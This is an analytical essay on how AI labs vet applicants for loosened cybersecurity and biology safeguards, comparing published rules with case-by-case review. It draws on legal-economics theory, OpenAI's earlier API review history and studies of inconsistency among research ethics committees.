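- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on Claude for defensive work, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing these in October. By December it was accepting applications at the Defense Access level.
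- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, including one that lets them write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

A company submits a separate application for each service or product, explaining how it works and what customers receive, and naming an officer who signs off on it. A company that serves customers without approval can be removed from the program.

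These categories are based on the idea that a malicious user needs direct access to a model to steer it toward harm. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that returns suggested patches and offers no way to ask for an exploit. Such limits should lower the risk considerably, but less so when the finding itself is dangerous. A report that pinpoints a flaw in widely used software also helps an attacker, even one who had little control over the model.

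Even here, Anthropic approves a service, not each job. If a firm sells the same penetration test to 50 clients, one approval would apparently cover all of them. The firm must still get each client's consent, and Anthropic relies on it to do so.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, whose vetting part used to be called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), Daybreak launched in May and gained its two tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10. Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches, while Red is for advanced authorized attacks and vulnerability research. As at Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Blue. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access "as an exception", but gives no way to apply for one.

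In the process OpenAI describes in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company first fills out a form about itself and its intended work. Persona, an identity-checking company, then verifies the business, and OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability. The decision specifies the tier, models, products and users. An administrator turns on access for particular people or projects, and in the Codex coding app each user must also switch it on before making a request.

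The guide suggests testing the access by asking for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. In the sample result, the exploit succeeds against a vulnerable local copy and fails against a patched one. Such an exploit is close to what the penetration tester originally wanted, and a successful applicant can get one within minutes of turning on the access.

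OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Because the last factor concerns the benefit of approving the applicant, a company that protects millions of people could have an advantage over an equally honest hobbyist.

OpenAI ties its access tiers to specific models more closely than Anthropic does. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Red organizations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model, but they need another approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. So an independent maintainer of open-source software can apply to use Anthropic's Mythos models with looser safeguards for defensive work, but can't apply for looser safeguards on OpenAI's best models. OpenAI's approach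 restricts capable models to a smaller group, but some legitimate defenders have to use weaker ones as a result.

For individuals, OpenAI focuses more on what happens to an account after approval. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check followed by a requirement to log in with a physical key. The ID check connects the account to a real person, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to use the account. An approved user who no longer has a qualifying key on the account can lose access.

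The terms that OpenAI attached to its Trusted Access for Cyber application put much of the responsibility on the customer. They define approved use cases as "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" carried out by the customer's own staff. That definition covers most honest security work and doesn't limit the customer to the projects in its application.

The customer also warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects", and has to report any material change while it uses the program. Giving false or misleading information, or failing to report a change, is a material breach of the contract. The warranty is stricter than a promise to be honest because, on its face, an innocent mistake can break it. The person who signs declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. If someone brings a claim because of a use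 that broke the terms, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on its liability.

OpenAI promises much less in return. It can take any action it considers necessary, in its sole discretion, to protect its services or its business. It can suspend access without a refund, ask for more documents, or add new conditions. Anthropic's December page also uses the words "sole discretion", but only for when the company sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's terms don't require a violation, so a customer that has followed every rule could lose access because OpenAI has become more worried about a model. That flexibility makes some sense when models change every few months, but a security firm can't safely promise clients a service that depends on access OpenAI can suspend at its discretion.

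Client work is a problem at OpenAI as well. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from its definition of internal use. A firm that tests clients' systems with their authorization therefore seems to be allowed under one page and excluded under the other. OpenAI directs companies with outward-facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

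OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The company uses them alongside other safeguards, some of which still apply to approved users.

### Biology programs

Anthropic's cybersecurity approval program adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so the biology blocks still apply to a company with Specialized Access.

OpenAI offers biologists several ways to request access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models and is open to organizations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. Organizations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply for GPT-Rosalind through a separate process. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. These institutions request an application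 from their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

The biology research terms resemble the cyber terms. They include the same warranty that the answers are true, the same duty to report changes and the same sole discretion. But they are stricter in two ways:

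- The customer may use the program only for activities described in its approved application. If a vaccine group approved for work on influenza starts a project on a different virus that its application didn't describe, it would probably need to go back to OpenAI. A Daybreak customer could switch from testing one of its own products to testing another without asking.
- The terms include controls against misuse by the customer's own staff. These include regular reviews of who has access, a channel for reporting misconduct, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorized access or misuse.

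These conditions make sense for a field in which one mistaken approval could contribute to a pandemic. They also fit how people in the field work, since those who legitimately handle dangerous pathogens almost always have an institution with a biosafety office, whereas many serious security researchers are independent. The conditions disadvantage small biotech companies, which may have a sound project but nobody to put in charge of insider threats.

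Anthropic was further behind in biology than in cybersecurity. When it narrowed Fable 5's biology block in August, it promised "trusted access pathways" for the professional work that remained blocked. In September, IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only, which meant researchers could not simply apply as penetration testers could.

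Anthropic also verifies scientists to help them use Claude more, which is separate from giving them permission to ask it about blocked subjects. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a special subscription plan for principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, and another program that provides up to $50,000 in usage credits per project.

### Google's Fairwind Program

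On July 21, 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized cyber model restricted to governments and trusted partners. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had published no criteria for choosing users.

Google later launched the Fairwind Program, which its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a way to bring advanced models to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives priority to defenders such as healthcare and telecommunications providers. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Approved organizations can analyze malware, reverse-engineer software, and simulate authorized attacks, for defensive or academic purposes. They may give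 access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and can't share or resell it.

These conditions are similar to those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google says less about how to meet them. Anthropic lists the certifications it accepts from testing firms, while Google tells Fairwind applicants only that it will respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria". Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, so a company must be a Google Cloud customer before it can apply.

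### Reasons, appeals and reapplication

If Anthropic turns the small testing firm down, it emails the decision. Anthropic doesn't promise an explanation or describe an appeal on the program page. The firm can keep any lower tier it received and apply again after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the firm has stronger evidence.

That advice is useful when the evidence was the problem. In October, the page also listed reasons why an organization might not get access, and some of them had little to do with evidence. Anthropic said it considered whether an organization's main business was defensive, which customers the work was ultimately for, the legal environment in which the organization operated, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Another certificate wouldn't help a company whose government can demand access. The December version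 leaves the list out, so new applicants know less about why they might be rejected.

OpenAI is more explicit about what it won't do after someone fails verification. Its support staff can't overturn the decision, grant access or give details about the checks behind it. The applicant can try again if the system offers another attempt. People who lose access because of their account security or subscription plan get a notice telling them which requirement they no longer meet.

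Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation would show a thief what to fix before the next attempt. But a lab could say "we couldn't confirm your business registration" without revealing much about its methods. An honest applicant could act on that, and a thief would learn little that isn't already in the published requirements.

Approved users can lose access because of a lab's own mistake. When a technical problem in OpenAI's verification process affected some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, OpenAI fixed it, removed access from those accounts and apologized, saying the error was its own. The users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of getting their access back. OpenAI may have been right to check them again if the original verification was unreliable, but users who had done nothing wrong lost access while they waited.

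Approved users can challenge a blocked request more easily than refused applicants can challenge their refusal. In its September approval email, Anthropic links to a form for reporting suspected false positives and says its team will review the specific block. OpenAI similarly invites approved users to contact support when it blocks a clearly defensive request. These are among the few points in either program where a person may look at a particular use, and both come after software has blocked the request.

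### No published approval or refusal rates

On their program pages, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't say how many applications they have received, approved or refused, or how many approvals they have narrowed or withdrawn. The published numbers are limits and targets, such as the cap of 75 users. Anthropic attributes slow Red Team reviews to high demand, but doesn't say how many firms are waiting.

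An approval rate would help, but it wouldn't show whether the decisions were right. If a lab approved 90% of applicants, its review might be lax, or its published requirements might have discouraged most of the people it would have refused from applying. Estimating wrongful refusals would require thoroughly investigating a sample of refused applications. Wrongful approvals are harder to count, because someone approved under false pretenses has every reason to look like an ordinary customer. The labs hold most of the records needed for either estimate. Outsiders could start to study refusals on a small scale. Anthropic lets applicants download a copy of what they submitted, so firms it refused could compare theirs with those of firms it approved.

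## When it pays to write the rule in advance

Individual review takes work on every application, while a classifier takes a lot of work to build but then gives each answer almost at once. Economists of law have studied this tradeoff since the 1970s, mostly with courts and regulators in mind. They conclude that the more often the same question comes up, the stronger the case for settling it in advance.

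### Paying once or paying every time

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, made an early case for choosing by total cost, the cost of writing a law plus the cost of applying it. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, credit them with the prediction that lawmakers will use rules more often where the conduct they regulate is similar. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, developed the idea further, arguing that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for whoever judges them afterwards.

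A legislature that wants to keep poisons out of the water supply can list the hazardous substances, which requires studies before any spill. Or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide later which ones count, but then somebody has to do the research for each lawsuit, and every firm has to guess in the meantime. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, applies this to dry cleaners. There are many of them, they all handle the same fluids, and few could research the effects on their own, so one study for all of them is well worth its cost. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the study may be a waste, because the situation it covers may never arise.

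The value of writing a rule in advance depends on how often people face the question it answers, which can be far more often than anyone disputes the answer. A user who reads the ban on ransomware and drops the idea has applied the rule with almost no effort, and no reviewer ever hears about it. A lab that counted only its applications and appeals would therefore underestimate how often its published policy guides people's decisions.

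Kaplow argues that a rule written in advance can be more refined than case-by-case judgment, because nobody commissions expert studies to decide a case with modest stakes. A tax code draws many more distinctions than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax bill. Likewise, Anthropic's policy distinguishes an insurer that pays a claim in full from one that pays part of it, a distinction a busy reviewer might never think of.

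The argument for rules is somewhat weaker for permissions than for penalties. One advantage of a rule is that people can predict the outcome before they act, but an applicant who waits for approval doesn't have to predict anything. A rule still has this advantage if the applicant has to invest first. For example, a company that builds a product before asking for permission would benefit from knowing the answer before it starts building.

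Change in the world works against detailed rules. Fon and Parisi have a lawmaker choose the level of detail that maximizes

N × V − F − N × C,

where N is how often the law applies, V is its value each time, F is the cost of writing it and C is the cost of applying it once. More detail raises V and F and lowers C. The lawmaker should keep adding detail until the next bit costs as much to write as it gains over all N uses. A higher N therefore justifies more detail. Faster change justifies less, because detailed provisions go out of date sooner than a phrase like "reasonable care".

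Fon and Parisi's model yields no general answer when both N and the speed of change increase. Frontier labs face both conditions, since they handle enormous numbers of requests and replace their models every few months. But unlike a legislature, they can amend a rule without a vote. Fon and Parisi count the difficulty of passing and coordinating new law as part of F, and that part is small for a lab, as Anthropic's repeated changes to Fable's safeguards suggest.

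### Why every rule is wrong in some cases

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization that people follow even where it defeats its own purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some 15-year-olds would drive carefully and some adults don't. An official who lets a careful 15-year-old drive is treating the age as a rule of thumb. If the age is a real rule, being under 16 is itself a reason to refuse, even if the official thinks the teenager would drive carefully.

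So even a well-drafted rule gives some wrong answers, and an official who corrected every one of them would be back to deciding case by case. Schauer also describes a middle position, in which the official decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among them. A reviewer at a lab who thinks "this applicant is fine, but if we say yes here, the requirement means nothing" is reasoning this way.

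Some of a rule's mistakes are easier to correct than others. If a restaurant bans dogs, admitting a guide dog narrows the ban, while turning away a customer's bear extends it to an animal it never mentioned. Schauer observes that narrowing a rule seems to take less authority than extending it, though this depends on which mistakes by officials one fears more. The labs' verification programs narrow a rule by letting penetration testers past a block that should never have applied to them. The block doesn't cover searching open-source code for flaws, and the programs do nothing to stop a thief from doing that with the public version of Fable 5.1.

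Exceptions also have to be written. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, compares three ways of deciding when airline pilots must stop flying:

- No one may fly after turning 60. Everybody understands this, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some dangerous younger ones in the air.
- No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This is close to what the regulator wants, but people will disagree about what it means.
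- No one may fly who falls into certain categories in a set of tables covering age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. This may be accurate, but it is hard to use.

An exception for unusually healthy 60-year-olds requires somebody to define "unusually healthy", which brings back the same three options. Anthropic had this problem when it decided to exempt trustworthy security firms from its cyber block. For small testing firms, it wrote something like Diver's tables: at least a year since registration, two certified testers, and a client reference. Its individual review contains many rules, and a capable firm that registered eight months ago fails one of them.

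### A formula for the choice

A simple formula puts these costs together:

total cost = F + n(c + e).

F is the cost of setting up the system, n is the number of decisions, c is the cost of making each one, and e is the expected damage from error in each one. Expected damage is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage it would do, counting wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

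In an invented example, a company can write a rule for F = $500,000 and apply it for c = $1 per request. The rule gives the wrong answer for 3% of requests, and each mistake costs $1,000, so e = $30 per request. The company could instead set up case review for F = $50,000. Each review costs c = $200, but reviewers know more about each case, so e = $10.

Over n decisions, the rule costs $500,000 + $31n and review costs $50,000 + $210n. The rule costs $450,000 more up front but saves $179 per decision, so the totals are equal after 450,000 ÷ 179, or about 2,514 decisions.

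Suppose the rule still gets 3% of its answers wrong, but each mistake now costs $10,000. This raises e to $300, so the rule costs $301 per decision, compared with $210 for review. The rule also costs more up front, so it starts out more expensive than review and the gap grows by $91 with each decision.

| Decisions | Rule, e = $30 | Rule, e = $300 | Case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $515,500 | $650,500 | $155,000 |
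| 10,000 | $810,000 | $3,510,000 | $2,150,000 |
| 100,000 | $3,600,000 | $30,600,000 | $21,050,000 |

High volume favors whichever system has the lower c + e, which qualifies the usual advice that it favors rules. In this example, the rule has the lower c + e only while its e is below $209. Close to that threshold, small changes in e greatly affect how many decisions the rule needs to catch up. At e = $200, it needs 50,000.

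Rewriting matters too, since the company pays at least part of F again each time. At 10,000 decisions a year, the rule with e = $30 is much cheaper than review. But if new models force the company to pay for four complete versions in a year, the rule costs $2.31 million and review, at $2.15 million, is slightly cheaper. (This assumes that the reviewers need no retraining, which is generous to review.)

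A company knows F and c from its own accounts, but e is much harder to find. Diver suggests an experiment that could help, in which a sample of people apply the rule to hypothetical cases. How often their answers match what the rule-writer wanted shows how well the rule serves its purpose, and how often they match each other shows how clear it is. Diver considers such measures expensive and imperfect. They also wouldn't measure the damage done by each mistake, which accounted for the difference between $30 and $300.

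### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats e as fixed, but people adapt to the system they face. Kaplow points out that precise rules can help tax evaders arrange their affairs to fall just outside them. A published rule on exploit development would similarly show a thief what to avoid asking for, and its e would rise as more people learned exactly what it covered. Review has a similar problem, because applicants learn what reviewers like to read.

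The comparison also omits what a rule-writer can learn from decided cases. Suppose the company in the example reviews its first 1,000 cases individually, and what it learns lowers the later rule's e from $30 to $15. Those reviews cost $260,000 including the setup, against $31,000 for handling the same cases under the rule. At $15 saved per decision, the company recovers the extra $229,000 about 15,300 decisions after the switch. A company that expects many more requests than that should start with review, even if it plans to adopt a rule later.

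Kaplow, however, questions why a legal system should wait for precedent to partly convert a standard into a rule. A study commissioned at the start may provide more information than a single case, and a rule can be revised later if better information turns up.

The formula adds up everyone's costs, but a company mostly notices its own. When a model wrongly refuses a penetration tester's request, the tester loses a day's work or a client, while the lab loses a subscription at most. Kaplow makes a similar point about regulators, who may care more about their own costs of writing and applying rules than about everyone else's costs of compliance. A lab could therefore choose a system that is cheaper for itself but more expensive overall.

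### OpenAI's review of every application

OpenAI went from individual review to fixed rules within about two and a half years. In June 2020 it opened an API that let developers build products on its GPT-3 text models. Developers waited on a list while OpenAI reviewed them, and they needed another approval before launching a product.

In this production review, OpenAI asked whether it supported that type of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Open-endedness mattered because an application that lets anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt is especially easy to misuse. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping a human in the loop, limiting the length or topic of the text, or restricting who could use the product. OpenAI planned to support more uses as it gained experience, and to define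 narrower categories where it was concerned about misuse.

Reviewers worked from an application form on which OpenAI asked for a short description, the limits on input and output, the intended customers and the safety measures. OpenAI also asked for a video of the application running, with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. The developer therefore had to build a working product before finding out whether it could launch. OpenAI typically promised a reply within two business days, though the reply might only be a request for more information.

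The published guidelines didn't settle much in advance. Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of a handbook for developers, advised readers to follow them to improve their chances of approval, but warned that the only way to get an answer was to go through the review.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were live. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that the company reviewed all of them and required safety measures such as rate limits and user verification before they went into production. Its models were generating about 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI could hardly have reviewed each output, so each approval was a decision about a product and everything its users might do with it.

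Case review works well for a few hundred decisions in nine months. In the invented example, 300 decisions cost $113,000 by review and $509,300 by rule. The real number of decisions was higher, since it includes every application that OpenAI turned down or sent back, and the real costs are unknown. Still, to use fixed rules in 2020, OpenAI would have had to write them for products that nobody had built yet.

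OpenAI developed its usage policies piece by piece, as their change history shows. In February 2021, the company clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In August it added information on code generation, and in November it revised its lists of disallowed uses and uses it almost always approved. By June 2022, it had reorganized the document into categories of applications, each with its own requirements. This looks a lot like Kaplow's conversion of a standard into rules, although OpenAI didn't publish the decisions behind the changes.

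### What OpenAI learned about misuse

Before it had any customers, OpenAI studied how people might misuse language models, and it worried most about disinformation campaigns. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these, or had expected them to be rare, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It was also slower to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

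In an early rule, OpenAI limited how much text an application could generate at once, because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that short posts, which could amplify misleading content, might be the greater risk.

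This is evidence against Kaplow's suggestion that a study at the start may do as well as waiting for cases, because OpenAI had done the research and was misled by it. But the evidence for individual review is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI found the spam and the racist role-play among real uses of its models, and monitoring could have caught them without any application process. Only the pilot, which had few customers, clearly shows a company learning from cases it had selected and watched.

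OpenAI's experience is also a reason to write some rules early, even bad ones. Where it had no policy, it responded slowly, presumably because it first had to decide whether it objected.

### The end of the application review

OpenAI phased out the system in three steps. On November 18, 2021, it ended the waitlist so that developers in supported countries could start experimenting right away, but it still reviewed products before they went live. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. A few months later, it added that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

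In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice president of products and partnerships, called the rate of misuse found so far "really, really low". He also saw value in learning to handle safety problems while the stakes were low. The low rate was reassuring, but it covered only the misuse that OpenAI had identified among developers it had already screened. Ending the waitlist could easily bring in a different group of developers. Axios also noted that the change should help OpenAI's business grow.

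OpenAI took the next step on October 25, 2022, when it let developers launch immediately if they complied with its policy and sent it an identifier for each end user. They still had to submit a description and a short video. On the company's forum, in *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer welcomed the change because approvals had involved long delays, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's promise of two business days. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. The earlier process, though slow, had given developers an answer before launch. Some developers wanted a quick approval in principle so they could get that answer before spending the money.

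Two weeks later, on November 9, OpenAI stopped requiring registration at all and relied on automated and manual monitoring. The company expected the change to prevent misuse more effectively and reduce friction for developers, according to a statement a developer quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

OpenAI was claiming that both c and e in the formula would fall. The lower c is easy to believe. The lower e is plausible for the products of 2022, because a reviewer saw a two-minute video and some promises, while monitoring covered what people actually did. A spammer could convincingly describe a newsletter tool but would still have to generate the spam with OpenAI's system. OpenAI published no error rates for either method, so outsiders can't check whether e fell.

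Otherwise the history fits the theory fairly well. The number of developers grew, many products resembled ones OpenAI had already seen, and by the time it stopped reviewing applications it had guidelines to replace the review. Facebook also moved from standards to rules as it grew. But a company that simply wanted more customers would also have dropped the review, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the timing.

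### Why individual review came back

The type of review that OpenAI had abandoned for ordinary products later came back for national security work, cybersecurity and biology.

The most obvious change is that mistakes cost more, since a working exploit can do far more damage than spam about a fake medicine. An equally accurate rule therefore has a much higher e, as in the example where e rose from $30 to $300. Monitoring also helps less, because closing an account doesn't take back the exploit.

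The missing information also differs. In November 2021, OpenAI banned adult content on its API because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and it planned to allow some acceptable uses as the system improved. That plan is reasonable if the difference between harmful and acceptable uses is visible in the text. For exploits it often isn't, so OpenAI has to collect outside evidence to lower e, which makes c high.

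Taken literally, though, the formula goes too far. With the rule's e at $300, it recommends reviewing every request, and no lab does that. It treats all requests as alike, whereas the expensive mistakes are concentrated in a few subjects. Suppose that the company in the example has 100,000 requests and all its costly errors fall within 5% of them. It could pay for both systems, apply the rule to everything, and send only those 5,000 requests to reviewers:

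| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Setting up the rule and the review | $550,000 |
| Applying the rule to 100,000 requests | $100,000 |
| Reviewing 5,000 requests at $200 each | $1,000,000 |
| Remaining errors, at $200 per reviewed request | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $2,650,000 |

The reviewers' errors cost an average of $10 per request across all requests, which becomes $200 when they all fall on one request in 20. The total is about an eighth of the cost of reviewing everything and less than a tenth of the cost of the rule alone. OpenAI does roughly this with cybersecurity. The approach depends on sorting the requests cheaply, which classifiers do well.

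The programs of 2026 save even more because they mostly approve requesters rather than individual requests. If a review costs $200 and the approved team then makes 1,000 requests, the review costs 20 cents per request, less than the $1 for applying the rule. The formula can account for this if n counts requesters for the review cost and requests for the cost of applying the rule. But e then depends on how well a single decision about the team suits its next 1,000 requests.

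The formula is less useful for national security. OpenAI's usage policies don't say why those uses require approval, and expected cost may not be the main reason. Schauer treats rules largely as a way of allocating power. A detailed rule lets customers work out for themselves whether a use is allowed, while an approval requirement keeps that decision with the company. OpenAI might want to keep it even if a good rule would have a lower expected cost, because the governments it works with, and the work it does with them, reveal a lot about the company.

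The hardest number to estimate is e for the worst misuses. Suppose one type of wrongful approval would do $300 million of damage. If it happens once in 10 million requests, it adds $30 to the rule's e, and if it happens once in a million, it adds $300. In the example, an extra $300 makes case review cheaper at every volume, provided review prevents most of the damage. A lab can't estimate such a rate from a few months of traffic in which no such approval has happened, and by the time it has more data, it will probably have replaced the model.

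## Consistency, and what ethics review boards show about it

A lab can't easily measure how often its reviewers make mistakes, because it has no list of right answers. But it can measure how often they disagree, which gives a minimum for their error rate. If two reviewers decide the same application differently, at least one of them is wrong, assuming the application has a right answer. So if pairs of reviewers disagree on 20% of applications, reviewers get at least 10% wrong on average. The true figure may be much higher, since two reviewers who agree can both be mistaken.

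Ethics boards have produced unusually good evidence on consistency. For decades, an American study that ran at 30 hospitals could need approval from 30 institutional review boards (IRBs), each reviewing the same application.

### How a board decides

In the United States, a researcher sends the board a protocol (the detailed study plan), the consent form, and any recruitment material. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule set the level of review, mostly according to risk. A study has "minimal risk" if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no greater than what people encounter in daily life or a routine checkup.

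- Exempt studies fall into certain low-risk categories, such as many anonymous surveys. Once someone at the institution confirms the category, the board usually has little or nothing to do.
- Expedited review covers minimal-risk studies of certain types. The chair or an experienced member can approve the study alone or ask for changes, but can't reject it.
- Full review takes place at a meeting with most of the board present, and a majority of those present must approve the study.

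The board has to find, among other things, that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and that the researchers will choose participants fairly. Members have to use judgment to apply these standards, and they tend to request changes. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at large medical institutions, in which the panels requested changes to the consent form 88% of the time.

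After approval, the researcher generally needs the board's permission to change the study. The board also reviews riskier studies at least once a year while they run, and can suspend its approval.

British committees do much the same job. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes 67 committees in England, all under the Health Research Authority (HRA). Each has up to 18 members, including lay people, and considers about six studies in a four-hour monthly meeting, which researchers can attend to answer questions. The committee then gives a favorable, unfavorable or provisional opinion. A provisional opinion lists what the researchers have to change or explain before the committee will decide. Anthropic does not promise a similar list to a penetration testing firm that it turns down.

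### One study, dozens of boards

*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues) reports a survey of the 42 American centers in a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, 31 of which replied. Their boards rated the risk of the same study anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 gave it full review. They required between one and four consent forms, and ten didn't require children's own agreement (assent) in addition to a parent's permission.

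A board that wants four forms may only be dividing up what another board puts in one. The disagreement about risk is harder to excuse, because the risk rating helps determine whether one person or the whole board reviews the study. The survey went only to participating centers, so it could have missed any hospital whose board had kept it out of the study.

Waiting times varied even more. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that approval of one protocol took between one and 303 days across 68 hospitals. Most boards gave the study expedited review, 17% required a full review, and others declared it exempt. Expedited reviews took a median of 30 days, compared with 25 for full reviews. Full reviews may have been faster because a fixed meeting date gives the board a deadline.

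All this review work may have protected nobody. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study whose nine sites exchanged over 15,000 pages of review material, about 1,700 per site, yet the study's essential procedures never changed substantially. No participant came to harm, but an observational study of this kind would probably have been safe without the reviews.

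These reports probably make boards look worse than they are. Angell, Sutton and colleagues point out in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* that much of the British evidence came from investigators who had sent one proposal to many committees and usually wrote about the process after it had frustrated them. Researchers whose proposals were approved quickly have much less reason to write a paper about it.

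### Identical applications in Britain and Australia

A planned experiment avoids some of this bias. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent an identical application to 12 British committees with the HRA's help. The committee members didn't know that other committees had it too. (Four committee coordinators noticed the duplicates, and the HRA told them about the experiment.) Some doctors stop milk feeds while a premature baby has a blood transfusion, and others continue them. The proposed trial would assign babies to one practice or the other at random.

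The most contentious feature was opt-out consent, under which a baby would join the trial unless the parents objected. Nine committees eventually approved the application, and three rejected it because they considered this form of consent invalid. One of the three reasoned that if parents could sign a form to opt out, they could just as well sign one to opt in.

So either three committees wrongly rejected the trial or nine wrongly approved it. Normally, a trial at several British hospitals goes to a single committee, so its researchers would never have learned that other committees disagreed. Based on these results, they would have had a one in four chance of rejection, depending on which committee reviewed their application. With only 12 committees, the real chance could plausibly be as low as 5% or as high as 50%. The committees were also volunteers. The HRA asked 88 committees, 27 agreed,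 and these 12 were drawn from those 27.

Even the committees that approved the trial demanded very different amounts of work. Eleven of the 12 asked for changes to between one and seven documents, and the researchers' written replies ran from 164 words to 5,227. The median time from the meeting to the final decision was 14 working days, with a range of 4 to 33.

The HRA runs its own exercises, called Shared Ethical Debates, in which around 20 committees review a real application that has already been through the system. The committees know it's an exercise, unlike those in the experiment with premature babies. Trace and Kolstoe analyzed the minutes of two of these debates. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. In the other, 20 considered a study of boxes meant to make it safer for a newborn to sleep in a parent's bed.

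McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren (2025) used the same method in Australia. In *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*, they sent committees a mock request to reuse individual participants' data from a 2018 clinical trial. In one version, the participants had given broad consent to future uses of their data. In the other, the original study did not mention future uses.

| Application | Committees | Approved | Asked for changes or information | Rejected |
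|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies (final decisions) | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese herbal medicine | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Reuse of data, broad consent | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reuse of data, silent on future use | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

In Australia, the only two approvals came where participants had consented to future use, as one would hope. But committees also rejected that version more often, in two cases out of six, compared with two out of 12 for the silent version. Numbers this small can't show that consent hurt the application. They do show six committees dividing evenly among approval, revision and rejection after reading the same papers. (Only 18 of the 188 Australian committees invited returned their records, so the results may not represent the rest.)

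The herbal medicine and sleep box rows probably overstate how often committees reject real applications, because the committees in those exercises couldn't question the researchers. In the experiment with premature babies, 11 committees asked for written answers before deciding, and nine then approved the trial. Trace and Kolstoe think a similar exchange would probably have changed some decisions in the two exercises.

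### The same answer for different reasons

The committees agreed even less about what was wrong with an application than about whether to approve it. In the herbal medicine exercise, they raised 130 different themes, of which only eight came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its themes that more than half the committees had raised. The average score was 0.23 for herbal medicine, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the premature babies. So on average, at least 65% of a committee's themes were ones that most of the others hadn't raised.

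The score penalizes a committee for spotting a real danger that every other committee missed, just as it would for an eccentric complaint about formatting. But many of the rarer themes in the herbal medicine exercise were requests to clarify or update documents, and it was unclear from the minutes why some committees rejected the trial while others asked for changes.

Trace and Kolstoe examined more than 20 of these exercises in *Reviewing code consistency is important*. They found that committees' decisions had broadly become more consistent over time, but their reasons still varied widely. Two provisional opinions count as the same decision even if one asks the researcher for a clearer leaflet and the other asks for a redesigned trial.

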